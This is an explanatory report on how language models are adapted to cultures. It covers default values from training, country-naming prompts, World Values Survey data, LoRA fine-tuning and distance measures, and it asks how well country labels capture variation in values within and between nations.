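# How language models are adapted to cultures, and what country labels leave out

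## What it means to adapt a language model to a culture

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and people ask them for advice as well as facts. They might ask whether a grown daughter should live alone or how openly to contradict a manager, and what counts as a good answer differs from one society to another. Adapting a model to a culture means changing the model, or the instructions it receives, so that its answers better fit a particular group of people. Researchers use the term "cultural alignment" for how closely a model's answers match those of a named group. In most of this work, the group is a country or the speakers of a language, and a country label (the name of a country attached to data or a prompt) stands in for the culture.

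### Where a model's default values come from

A model has default values before anyone adapts it, in the sense that its answers to questions of opinion lean in consistent directions. Training produces these values in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, so its answers depend on who wrote that text. Some regions contribute far less than others. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* cites a review of more than 1,800 datasets by the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group, in which creators in Africa and South America accounted for less than 0.2%. Representation is also uneven within countries. On health attitudes, *Implicit bias in digital health* found that models represent internet users more faithfully than people who are offline, and richer and better-educated groups more faithfully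 than poorer ones.

The second stage, post-training, turns a predictor of text into an assistant. It usually begins with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, in this case instructions paired with good responses. Preference training often follows, using pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. To find out which step sets a model's values, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, saved copies of small Llama and Qwen models at intervals during post-training and asked each copy 550 value-laden questions. Most of the change in values happened early in fine-tuning. One Llama model, fine-tuned on real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, became much more neutral about immigration (the probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38), and nearly all of this shift happened in the first tenth of the training. The same model,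 fine-tuned instead on a synthetic set of instructions, moved towards supporting immigration. Standard preference training then changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers in the common datasets expressed nearly the same values. Bhatia and colleagues did not study pre-training, and their models had at most eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that make up a model), so it is still unclear how much each stage contributes to the values of a large commercial model.

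What the defaults look like is better documented. In an audit from December 2025, Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models a 24-question survey that scores a population on six dimensions, among them individualism and acceptance of unequal power. The dimensions come from the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. Each model answered the survey fifty times, and the researchers added up the gaps between its six scores and those of China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. Five of the eight came closest to the United States: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 came closest to Iran, and Mistral Large was not near any of the six. The DeepSeek models lay furthest from China, by more than 40 points per dimension on average. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) reports the same American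 lean in DeepSeek's models. (WEIRD is short for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.)

Luther and Brown attribute this to the training data rather than the developer's home country. That is plausible, but they did not examine any training data. "Closest to the United States" is a coarse finding because the comparison included only six countries. The next experiment shows that on a map of 107 countries and territories, GPT-4o was closest to Finland, Andorra and the Netherlands.

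### Naming a country in the prompt

The simplest way to adapt a model to a culture is to tell it which country to answer for. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test of this method in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. They asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, the ten survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. The map places countries along two axes, one from survival values (economic and physical security first) to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values. The models answered first as an average human being and then as an average human being born and living in a given country.

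When the prompt named no country, all five models landed near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country reduced GPT-4o's average distance from that country's real position from 2.42 to 1.57, and brought the model closer for 71% of the countries. For Jordan, the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. For Finland, which the model had nearly matched before the prompt named it, the distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

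The result for France was similar to Finland's. When Luther and Brown told their eight models to answer for France, all eight ended up closer to the United States than to France, and their total distance to France grew by 14%. Summed over all six countries, naming the country helped seven of the eight models, but Llama 3.1 got 27% worse. Luther and Brown suspect that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 moved too far when given a country. Perhaps models respond to a country's name with an exaggerated picture of its people, which would help where their default answers were far from that country's and hurt where they were already close. That would fit the Finnish result, but neither experiment tests it.

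Newer work finds the same partial success in open-weight models, which anyone can download. Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the map experiment on five of them. All five started in one small, Western-leaning region of the map. Adding a sentence that told the model it was a citizen of the country cut the average distance for every model, from 2.22 to 0.97 for Llama 3.3 and from 3.15 to 1.78 for the larger GPT-OSS. Software that searched for better wording improved on that sentence for four of the five. Any method that retrains a model for a country therefore has to do better than a well-chosen one-line prompt.

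A persona prompt has a language model answer as a person of a stated country, age, sex, religion or other trait. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, combined three countries with sex, four age bands and three levels of education to make 72 possible personas. They dropped nine that had fewer than ten real respondents to compare with. Adding traits makes a persona more specific but leaves fewer people to check it against. Personas are also limited because such traits explain less than 10% of the variation in people's judgements on most subjective tasks, according to earlier work by Hu and Collier that Czolgowski and Iyasele cite.

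### The World Values Survey

Nearly all of these comparisons need a record of what people in a country think, usually the World Values Survey (WVS). The survey began in 1981 and has covered almost 120 societies in successive waves, with a standard questionnaire on religion, family, work, politics and trust. Most of the studies here use Wave 7, which ran from 2017 to 2022, so a model trained on it learns answers that people gave some years ago. An eighth wave started in January 2024 and should finish in 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)* page.

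The World Values Survey samples adults living in private households, whatever their nationality or language. It sets an effective sample of 1,200 people for most countries, 1,000 for those with under two million inhabitants and at least 1,500 for large and diverse ones such as China or Brazil. Interviewers mostly ask the questions face to face. National teams must translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks, so speakers of less common languages may have to answer in a second language.

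A typical item in the World Values Survey questionnaire is Q29: "On the whole, men make better political leaders than women do." The respondent picks one of four options, and the interviewer records the answer as a number from 1 ("strongly agree") to 4 ("strongly disagree"). Other items use ten-point scales. "Don't know" is coded as −1 and a refusal as −2, and interviewers are not allowed to read either out as a choice. The result is a table with a row for each person and a column for each question.

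*WORLDVALUESBENCH* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) adapts that table for language models. It rewrites 239 of the questions as single sentences asking for a rating and pairs them with 42 facts about each respondent. This gives more than 20 million examples, each linking a person's traits and a question to the answer that person gave. "Don't know" and refusals are counted as missing data, which is sensible for scoring but leaves a model trained on the data with no examples of people declining to take a side.

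### Fine-tuning for a culture, in five steps

A prompt leaves the model as it was. Fine-tuning changes its weights, and the cheap way of doing so is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights. As *BaLoRA* (2026) explains the method, each layer of the network normally multiplies its input x by a large table of weights W. LoRA adds a correction made from two thin tables, A and B, so that the output becomes

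y = Wx + BAx.

Only A and B change during training. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. After training, the developer can add the correction to W without adding computation when the model runs. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights, while a correction of rank 8 (A with eight rows, B with eight columns) has 65,536 weights to train, or 0.4% as many.

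With or without LoRA, the work goes through the same five steps.

1. Choose a category. Usually it is a country or a language, though it can be a region, a religion or a whole persona.
2. Gather data that carries the label. Survey answers are the commonest kind. Written norms, dialogues and online posts also serve.
3. Choose what the model should output. Suppose that 40% of a country strongly agree with a statement, 30% agree, 20% disagree and 10% strongly disagree. The modal answer, the one that more people choose than any other, is "strongly agree". The average, with the options numbered 1 to 4, is exactly 2, or "agree", which fewer than a third of the people chose. CultureLLM, an early system, trains on averages. A third possibility is the answer distribution itself, the share of people behind each option.
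4. Train.
5. Test, on questions that the training left out and preferably on other groups as well, since a gain for one may be a loss for another.

Czolgowski and Iyasele went through all five on a small scale. Their categories were the personas that each model had represented worst. The data came from WVS questions answered by the same kinds of people, with fewer than 1,200 training pairs in all, and LoRA training took under 15 minutes on one GPU. For the test, they held back one question, about how important God is in the respondent's life, and also asked it of the untargeted personas.

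Most descriptions of the process give the third step the least attention, but it determines much of the result. Developers who train a model on a country's most common or average answer have already chosen to represent that country with a single view.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

Researchers compare a model with a population by collecting many answers from the model and measuring how far their distribution is from the survey's. The common measure is earth mover's distance, also called Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a row of piles of earth, the distance is the amount of earth that must be moved to turn one row into the other, multiplied by how far it has to go. For ordered options, a simpler calculation is to keep a running total of each distribution from the first option onwards and sum the gaps between the two totals at every option. Dividing by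 the number of options minus one gives a result between 0 (identical distributions) and 1 (all the model's answers at one end and all the survey's at the other).

Take the population from step 3 and a model that picks the first option 70% of the time and each of the others 10%.

| Option | Survey | Model | Survey, running total | Model, running total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
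| Agree | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Disagree | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Strongly disagree | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The gaps sum to 0.4, and 0.4 divided by 3 is about 0.13. Counting the moves directly also gives 0.4, because 0.2 of the earth moves one place, from "strongly agree" to "agree", and 0.1 moves two places, from "strongly agree" to "disagree".

The measure suits surveys because it takes the order of the options into account. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a question that everyone answers with 1. Some common statistical measures give the same score to a model that always answers 2, which is nearly right, and a model that always answers 10, which is badly wrong.

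A low score still needs a baseline for comparison. In the example, a model that chose among the four options at random would score 0.17, only slightly worse than 0.13, and one that always said "agree" would score 0.27. This is a practical problem, because Zhao and colleagues tested two seven-billion-parameter models and both did worse than random choice.

### Three aims under one name

"Cultural alignment" can mean at least three things. A model may correctly answer questions about a culture's customs, such as whether a guest should decline food once before accepting it. It may predict what members of the culture would say, such as the share who would call religion very important. Or it may follow the culture's values when it gives advice or drafts a letter. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) draws on more than 50 papers and finds that researchers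 usually use proxies for culture, such as countries, survey answers or trivia. A benchmark can therefore look cross-cultural while testing only a small part of culture.

A model can succeed at one of these aims without succeeding at the others. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four recent models 101 questions from the World Values Survey (WVS) in three ways. They told the model that the user came from a particular country, asked it to answer as a person from there, or asked it to predict how such a person would answer. Mentioning the user's country brought GPT-5.4's answers closer to the survey by 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the persona brought them closer by 0.031 and the prediction by 0.073. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed the same order, but the wording made almost no difference for Claude Sonnet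 4.6. Even prediction closed only about a fifth of GPT-5.4's original gap. Some of that gap was unavoidable because the test compared a single answer with those of a whole population, whose members disagree.

A model may succeed at one kind of prediction and fail at another. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, in work that Czolgowski and Iyasele review, found that models could often state a group's likely spread of opinion and then fail to reproduce it when they answered as one respondent at a time.

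Behaviour is the aim that matters most to users and has the least evidence. Tao and colleagues note that people's survey answers correlate with what they do, but warn against assuming the same of models. Eren and colleagues give a similar warning about their own map distances. Some researchers have begun to test behaviour directly. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) turns ten WVS value markers, such as caution about trusting people, into situations that call for a decision. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* found a difference that survey scores would not have revealed. Models that read about a friend's low mood in English judged the depression more severe than when they read the same account in Chinese, and were more likely to suggest a therapist.

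The third aim also raises the question of whether a model should act on the majority's values at all, which measurement cannot settle. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether a user's country should change the answer, but Zhao and colleagues caution that a deployed model should not always base its output on a person's demographic traits. For example, a woman in Cairo who asks whether to take a job abroad may disagree with most Egyptians about it, and she has not asked for their view.

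## How researchers decide what counts as one culture

A woman in Cairo could enter a dataset as an Arabic speaker, an Egyptian, a Cairene, a Muslim or a Christian, or a resident of the "African-Islamic" zone of the Inglehart–Welzel map. Her answers would be the same under every label, but each label would group them with different people's answers. Each label is a proxy, an easily recorded stand-in for culture. The choice of label limits all later fine-tuning. For example, a model trained on data labelled only "Egypt" cannot learn from those labels how Cairo differs from the countryside.

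### How a group of people becomes a label

Some labels summarize a country by averaging many people's answers. Hofstede's first survey covered 116,000 people working with IBM in 40 countries, according to *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (2022), and he reduced their answers to a score for each country on the first four of his six dimensions. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) turns these dimensions into words for a prompt. It describes China as "highly hierarchical, moderately collective", followed by four more traits, and Mexico's description begins with the same two. These phrases leave out how much Chinese or Mexican respondents differed among themselves.

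Other labels are based on where a text appeared. *Not What, But How* (2026) uses country-level subreddits (forums on the discussion site Reddit) as a proxy for culture. These labels are easy to collect, but people who post in a country's forum may not live there or resemble those who do.

The categories also vary in size. *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025) groups countries into cultural regions and uses a model, called a "regional value agent", to answer for each region. A language can span several countries, like Spanish, or be spoken mainly in part of one, like Javanese. The IndoCulture dataset distinguishes eleven of Indonesia's provinces. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), Yao, Hwang and colleagues recruited people by region within China and by ethnic group within Singapore.

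### Which labels researchers use

Researchers use language as a stand-in for culture far more often than anything else. In *CULTUREMINE*, Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) tagged 378 papers on culture in language technology, mostly from the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive. Of these, 72.8% mainly rely on language, 22.2% on a country or region, and 5% on something else.

A few languages and countries get most of the attention. Among the papers that study at most ten groups, over half of those organised by language include English and around a third include Chinese. Together they cover 113 languages, but only nine of these appear in twenty or more papers. Of the papers organised by geography, around half include the United States and India, and around a third include China. Most of the other places appear in five papers or fewer.

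The 72.8% probably overstates the role of language in work on values. Chakraborty and colleagues also counted research on translation and language style, where a language is the natural unit, and their collection has relatively few papers that predict survey answers. Countries are more prominent in other counts. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, found that 36% of 57 papers from 2022 to 2024 used nationality. Bagheri Nezhad cites a review by Wu and colleagues, which found that 105 cultural-alignment benchmarks concentrated heavily on national categories and majority populations.

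Zhou and colleagues also recorded the limitations reported in the 57 papers. The most common, reported in 40% of them, was covering too few cultures. Researchers questioned their choice of proxy in about 37% of the papers, and in 28% they said specifically that their categories were too coarse to capture differences within a group. Another 12% noted that a fixed dataset cannot follow a culture as it changes. Because these figures count only the limitations that researchers reported, coarse categories must be more common than 28%. A team with a fixed budget also has to choose between adding countries and dividing the ones it already covers into smaller groups.

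### The case for coarse labels

Cost is one reason coarse labels persist. Yao and colleagues recruited more than 150 people for each of four communities (China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore). The World Values Survey and its European counterpart together already cover 92 countries, and recruiting at that rate for all of them would take about 14,000 people.

Those surveys also draw their samples by country. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) relies on them because each sample represents the national population by gender, age, education and religion. The samples are only guaranteed to represent the country as a whole, and using a finer label than country can make estimates less accurate because fewer respondents fall under it. If half of 1,200 randomly chosen respondents agree with a statement, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. For a group of 100 people within that sample,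 it is about 10 points, even if those 100 are typical of their group.

Researchers also have reasons beyond the data to treat a country as one culture. National governments set much of marriage law and schooling, so people in one country live with the same institutions even when they disagree about them. Users can also easily say which country they are from, whereas few could place themselves on a scale from traditional to secular values.

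Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, in *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), call equating culture with country a "gross simplification" but argue that a bird's-eye view is useful for studying broad effects. That seems right for research that compares models, but the argument is weaker for a product that has to advise one person.

How well a country label works also depends on the subject. *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, describes a study of 170 countries and nine domains of culture. Currencies mostly differ from one country to the next, while religion divides countries into a few large blocs. Food falls in between, because neighbouring countries share ingredients and cooking styles but keep local differences. A country label therefore suits currency much better than food. All eight models in the study treated national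 dishes as if they were as specific to one country as currencies are.

### Language and country are different signals

Developers could hope that a user's language will tell a model which culture to adapt to. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, tested language and country separately. The audit gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or leave ageing parents for a job abroad. For nine countries, each dilemma came in three forms:

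- in the country's language, with no country named
- in that language, with a sentence such as "I am from India"
- in English, with the same sentence.

The English text with no country named was the baseline and represented the United States. Two other language models scored all 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and the audit averaged their scores.

The first two columns of results below give Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The last column is in points on the five-point scale. A minus sign means more collectivist advice.

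| Model | Local language only, against baseline (d) | English with country named, against baseline (d) | Local language against English, country named in both (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.32 | −0.61 | +0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.75 | −1.21 | +0.14 |

For every model, naming the country had a larger effect than changing the language. These estimates are imprecise because the baseline has only ten answers per model. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of naming the country runs from −1.86 to −0.72 for Gemini, but Claude's includes zero.

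The last column is a cleaner test of language because the country stays the same. In the local language, Claude's advice became slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist, while GPT-5.4 showed no clear change. The p-values are 0.017 for Claude, 0.034 for Gemini and 0.097 for GPT-5.4. Correcting for three tests would make Claude's result borderline and the other two not significant. The same two judges scored all three models, so a judge's tendency to read Hindi or Korean text as more collectivist could not explain why Claude and Gemini moved in opposite directions.

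Nigeria is the clearest example of why language cannot serve as a proxy for country. Its dilemmas were in English, so without a country name they were the same as the American ones, and the answers scored almost the same (4.17 against 4.23). Adding "I am from Nigeria" lowered the score to about 3.8.

The audit's main result deserves less trust. The audit reports that the models' advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values, as measured by the World Values Survey, would predict. But its figures place China at the very bottom of the scale on attitudes to authority and Mexico at the very top. If the scale ran from the lowest possible answer to the highest, as the audit describes, every respondent in China would have had to give the lowest answer and every respondent in Mexico the highest. The comparison between languages does not use these figures.

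In larger experiments, too, naming the country mattered more than the choice of language. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked ten models 63 survey questions in eleven languages. Naming a culture brought the answers closer to those of real respondents than switching language did, and doing both worked no better than naming the culture in an English prompt. Wedgwood and colleagues also found that country cues generally changed answers more than language did, though not always in the direction of the survey results.

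*The Masked Advantage* (2026) compared about 80 models on factual questions about local culture and on culturally neutral ones, in English and in local languages. Many models did worse in the local language overall, but after adjusting for that general weakness, the study found that the local language gave better access to local knowledge in nearly every setting. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) found that naming the culture produced more stereotyped answers than asking in the local language without naming it.

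*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) suggests that a country's name works as a rough summary of values for a language model. Adding nationality made a large difference to personas built from traits such as age and education, but only a modest difference to personas that already described the person's values.

### Culture as something people do

Zhou and colleagues doubt that a culture is a group to which a person simply belongs, which is a deeper objection than coarseness. They draw on sociocultural linguistics, which studies how people use language to position themselves and others. In this view, identity emerges in interaction and has several levels at once, from nationality to a role in a single conversation. Its meaning comes from its relation to other identities. People build it with signs, such as an accent or a style of make-up, whose meaning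 depends on the setting.

The linguist Norma Mendoza-Denton recorded two Latina students from rival gangs at a high school. One challenged the other in Spanish, and the other replied, mostly in English, that her Spanish was not good enough. A dataset could easily give both girls the same ethnicity and two languages, but they were disputing who could claim to be authentically Mexican. Their argument also reinforced Spanish as a mark of that identity.

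If this is right, smaller groups will not be enough, because a province or an ethnic group is still a fixed category. The theory also gives reason to doubt cultural facts mined from online discussion, which Zhou and colleagues regard as stereotypes.

Yao and colleagues provide some evidence that people's priorities among values depend on the setting. Their participants' scores on general value questionnaires only weakly predicted which values they put first in concrete situations, and these priorities could reverse from one topic to another. The researchers still argue that cultural communities are a necessary level between one universal standard and a separate model of each user, because data on individuals is expensive and judgements about family or work depend partly on shared expectations.

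To decide who belongs to a community, the researchers look at nationality, ethnicity, country and length of residence, main language, family background and how people describe themselves. They accept participants whose indicators together suggest a lasting connection to the community. This is much more careful than using a country label. But it may exclude the people whom fixed membership describes worst, those whose indicators conflict, such as a Korean citizen who grew up in Japan.

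Zhou and colleagues' theory of culture is hard to turn into a training method because fine-tuning needs a target, and they acknowledge a gap between the theory and what current methods can model. National averages can still describe a population accurately under this theory, but they can be a poor guide to what one of its members would do in a particular conversation.

### Aiming at localization

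Zhou and colleagues propose localization as a more modest goal for current systems. Software companies already localize products when they translate an interface for a chosen list of markets, which does not require a general understanding of each culture. Developers of language models would likewise specify the application, its users and how it should behave for them.

The most useful way to group users might have nothing to do with nationality. Zhou and colleagues suggest that for a health chatbot, differences in medical literacy may matter more, and that developers can act on them by changing how the chatbot explains things. The right amount of adaptation would also vary by application. A recipe app might offer local substitutes for an ingredient, while a health service might do better to avoid assumptions about a patient's culture.

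In practice, this would change the first and last of the five steps. Developers would begin with the task and ask which differences between users affect what counts as a good answer. They would test the finished application instead of giving the model a values questionnaire. For example, they could check whether a shopping agent buys food that breaks a customer's religious rules. They would also have to say whom they had left out. A website that offers its interface in "Spanish" has picked one variety of the language, usually without giving users a choice.

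Zhou and colleagues do not test the proposal, which best suits products with a narrow purpose. A general chatbot gets questions about recipes, marriages and managers from people its developers cannot list in advance. The developers would have to localize it one use at a time, or use broad labels for the uses they had not covered.

A model can also ask users about their background. In a second experiment that MBZUAI describes, GPT-4o played users based on the real breakfast habits of ten volunteers, and six models recommended recipes to them in 1,200 conversations. The Llama models asked better questions and gave more fitting recipes than the Gemma models, which had done well on tests of cultural facts. Aya-8B improved only when its instructions prompted it to ask about the user's background. Seven of the volunteers rated a sample of the conversations. Their rankings broadly matched the automated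 scores, but they found the recipes repetitive and shallow, mostly clichés or small variations on a single dish.

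## How much values differ between countries and within them

A language model can learn about people's values from a country label only if people in the same country have more similar values than people in different countries. Social scientists have disagreed about the extent of this similarity since the 1980s, when Hofstede's scores made it easy to treat a country as a culture. They measure it by splitting the variation in people's values into differences between countries and differences within them.

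### Splitting the variation in two

The usual measure of how much people differ is the variance, the average squared distance between each person's answer and the overall average. Its square root is the standard deviation, which is easier to read because it is in the same units as the answers. When people belong to different countries, the variance splits exactly into two parts:

between countries: B = Σ pᵢ(mᵢ − M)²

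within countries: W = Σ pᵢsᵢ²

Here M is the overall average answer, pᵢ is country i's share of all the people, mᵢ is its average answer, and sᵢ is the standard deviation of its answers. The total variance is B + W, and the share the country label explains is B / (B + W).

Suppose two equally large countries answer a question on a ten-point scale. The average is 5 in one and 6 in the other, and the standard deviation is 2.5 in both. The overall average is 5.5, so each country's average lies half a point from it, and the variance between countries (B) is 0.5², or 0.25. The variance within countries (W) is 2.5², or 6.25. The total variance is therefore 6.50, and the country label explains 0.25 / 6.50, or about 4%, of it.

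The two populations overlap heavily, even though a one-point gap would look large in a chart of national averages. If answers follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), a random person from the country with the lower average will score higher than a random person from the other country about 39% of the time, compared with 50% if the countries did not differ. The first person's answer minus the second's averages −1, with a standard deviation of √(6.25 + 6.25), or about 3.54, so it is above zero in about 39% of pairs.

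The table gives the same calculation for wider gaps. The last column compares guessing a person's answer from their country's average with guessing it from the overall average.

| Gap between the averages | Variation the label explains | Chance that the person from the lower country scores higher | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4% | 39% | 2% |
| 2.5 points | 20% | 24% | 11% |
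| 5 points | 50% | 8% | 29% |

The explained share also depends on which countries are compared. Adding a third country of the same size and spread, with an average of 5.5, would lower it from 4% to 2.6% without any change in the original two. Results from different sets of countries are therefore only roughly comparable.

### What large surveys have found

Hofstede calculated that country accounted for 4.2% of the variance in IBM employees' answers to his survey, close to the figure in the example. Gerhart and Fang later reanalysed his data and found between 1% and 7% for the questions behind his dimensions. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) cites both results but reports a higher share. It pooled 558 studies that had measured Hofstede's original four dimensions: individualism, acceptance of unequal power, discomfort with uncertainty, and "masculinity",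 his term for a preference for competition and success over care and quality of life. Differences between countries made up 16–21% of the variation, depending on the dimension, and the rest was within countries.

Taras and colleagues' figure is higher partly because they did not have individual answers and used the average of each sample instead. This leaves out the differences between people in the same sample, and including them would probably lower the country's share. The researchers also had too little data on some countries and merged them into regions, which lowers the country's share. All the Arab countries counted as one, for example, so any differences between them went into the "within" part. The participants were 29 years old on average, with 14 years of education, so the pool does not represent whole national populations.

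Taras and colleagues then grouped the same samples in other ways. Occupation, divided into seven categories, explained nearly half of the variation in acceptance of unequal power, far more than country did. For masculinity, country explained more than occupation, 18.5% against 12.8%. Age and sex explained very little. The researchers also looked for the groupings that best separated the samples, and on individualism they found only four, divided mainly by personal and national wealth. They suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may share more work-related values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away.

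They also report that national conditions such as economic freedom, corruption and crime separate the samples better than country does. These measures are of limited use for adapting a model, because everyone in a country has the same score at a given time. They can group similar countries but cannot distinguish between two people in the same country.

Research on individual answers also found limited differences between countries. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, combined three sources:

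- the Schwartz Value Survey, with 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries
- the Portrait Values Questionnaire, with representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries
- the World Values Survey, with representative samples of 84,887 people in 62 countries.

They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. Values to do with autonomy, relationships and competence were important nearly everywhere, and people largely agreed about them. Only conformity values looked like good candidates for measuring culture as something a society shares.

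Surveys like these could miss real differences between countries if people judge themselves against their neighbours. A person of average piety in a very religious country might then give the same answer as a person of average piety in a secular one. Fischer and Schwartz ruled out this explanation for their results, along with differences in how people use answer scales.

They conclude that the evidence refutes strong claims that culture determines values. However, *Examining Variability in Values Attributed to Culture* points out that there is no definitive cut-off for how large a share would support such a claim. It uses personality as a benchmark instead, on the grounds that culture arguably does not determine personality.

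Ethnicity also leaves most of the variation in values unexplained. *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2017) uses survey data from 76 countries. It finds that a person's ethnic group helps predict their values, but that values vary more within ethnic groups than between them, and that ethnically diverse countries are not more diverse in their values. Adding ethnicity to a country label would therefore usually explain only a small part of the variation that the country label misses. That part may still matter, because the paper links it to outcomes such as civil conflict.

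### Why accurate national averages can still mislead

Hofstede meant his scores to compare nations, not to describe individuals. When critics pointed to the variety within countries, he replied that his model applies only to such comparisons, and only with matched samples, such as people who do similar jobs for the same company. He also argued that nations are "usually the only kind of units available for comparison".

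In 2021, Akaliyski, Welzel, Bond and Minkov (who had also published with Hofstede) went further than earlier defenders, arguing that nations are powerful cultural units around which people organise themselves. According to the summary in *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), they hold that the nation has a stronger effect than demographic differences within a country or religions shared across the world. Critics reply that many borders were never drawn around a culture. Taras and colleagues give the example of Nigeria, which British administrators created in 1914 by merging two colonies for convenience.

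National averages can be as distinct as the defenders believe even when most of the variation lies within countries, because averaging over many people cancels out most of their individual differences and leaves the small difference between the two populations. In the two-country example, if a survey sampled 1,200 people at random in each country, the standard error of each average (the typical error due to sampling) would be 2.5 / √1,200, or about 0.07 points. The one-point gap is about ten times the standard error of the difference, so repeated surveys would almost never put the countries in the wrong order. But knowing a person's country reduces the error in guessing their answer by only 2%.

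The averages are more stable over time for some values than for others. In the studies that Taras and colleagues pooled, individualism and masculinity changed little, while acceptance of unequal power and discomfort with uncertainty fell worldwide. Countries could still keep the same ranking as these values declined. Some of the differences may also come from the questionnaire. Wightman and colleagues cite Alemán and Woods's warning that the World Values Survey's value scales do not support meaningful comparisons outside advanced post-industrial democracies.

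The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a group's average describes an individual member. McSweeney's criticism of Hofstede and his followers in *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) centres on this fallacy. McSweeney argues that national scores are invalid and misleading when used to describe anything below the national level, including individuals, organisations and groups of consumers. People who rely on the scores may also overlook other causes of behaviour. For example, a manager who attributes a Japanese employee's silence in a meeting to Japanese culture may not notice that the employee is new to the job. A developer commits the ecological fallacy by telling a model that Chinese people respect hierarchy and letting it advise an individual Chinese user on that basis.

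The fallacy can also affect the dimensions themselves. Brewer and Venaik, in *The ecological fallacy in national culture research*, stress that Hofstede developed his dimensions only at the national level. Two questions' averages can rise and fall together across countries even when people's answers within a country do not. Suppose three people in one country answer two questions with 1 and 3, 2 and 2, and 3 and 1, and three people in another answer with 4 and 6, 5 and 5, and 6 and 4. The second country has the higher average on both questions, but within each country, people who score higher on one question score lower on the other.

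A dimension built from national averages describes countries, and a person may have no meaningful score on it. Scoring a language model on Hofstede's dimensions, as Luther and Brown did, calls for similar caution, because a model's answers may not correlate with each other the way national averages do.

Hofstede and McSweeney agree that a national score does not describe an individual. The harder disagreement is about why countries differ. The nation itself may shape people's values, or countries may differ mainly because they have different mixes of rich and poor, religious and secular, or more and less educated people.

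### Country and social group in Europe

Wightman and colleagues examined whose values language models match. They used the eleventh wave of the European Social Survey, which had 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. They put 47 of its questions about values and opinions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral. They asked each model every question 20 times, in English, and kept its most frequent answer. They dropped eight questions, many of them controversial, that at least one model refused to answer every time.

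For each question, the researchers divided the gap between the person's answer and the model's by the number of options and subtracted the result from 1. If a person chose 4 and a model chose 2 on a five-point scale, the score was 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. They averaged these scores over the questions to get each respondent's alignment score with each model. They then tested how well they could predict the alignment scores of respondents whose data they had not used to fit the predictions.

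Country alone explained between 15% and 22% of the variation in individual scores for eight of the ten models, 7.3% for Mistral Large and 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. It explained about as much as, or more than, 15 social characteristics combined, including education, income, occupation, age and religion. Country and these characteristics each added information that the other lacked. Together, they explained between 28% and 43% of the variation, leaving more than half unexplained for every model.

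Wightman and colleagues tested whether countries differed only in their mix of people by reweighting respondents so that each country's sample resembled the whole European sample in its social make-up. If the mix explained the differences, the national averages should have moved much closer together, but they barely did. The standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 0.0249 to 0.0241 for GPT-5.5. This supports the view that country matters in its own right, although the weighting did not fully even out religious denomination and could not account for characteristics outside the 15.

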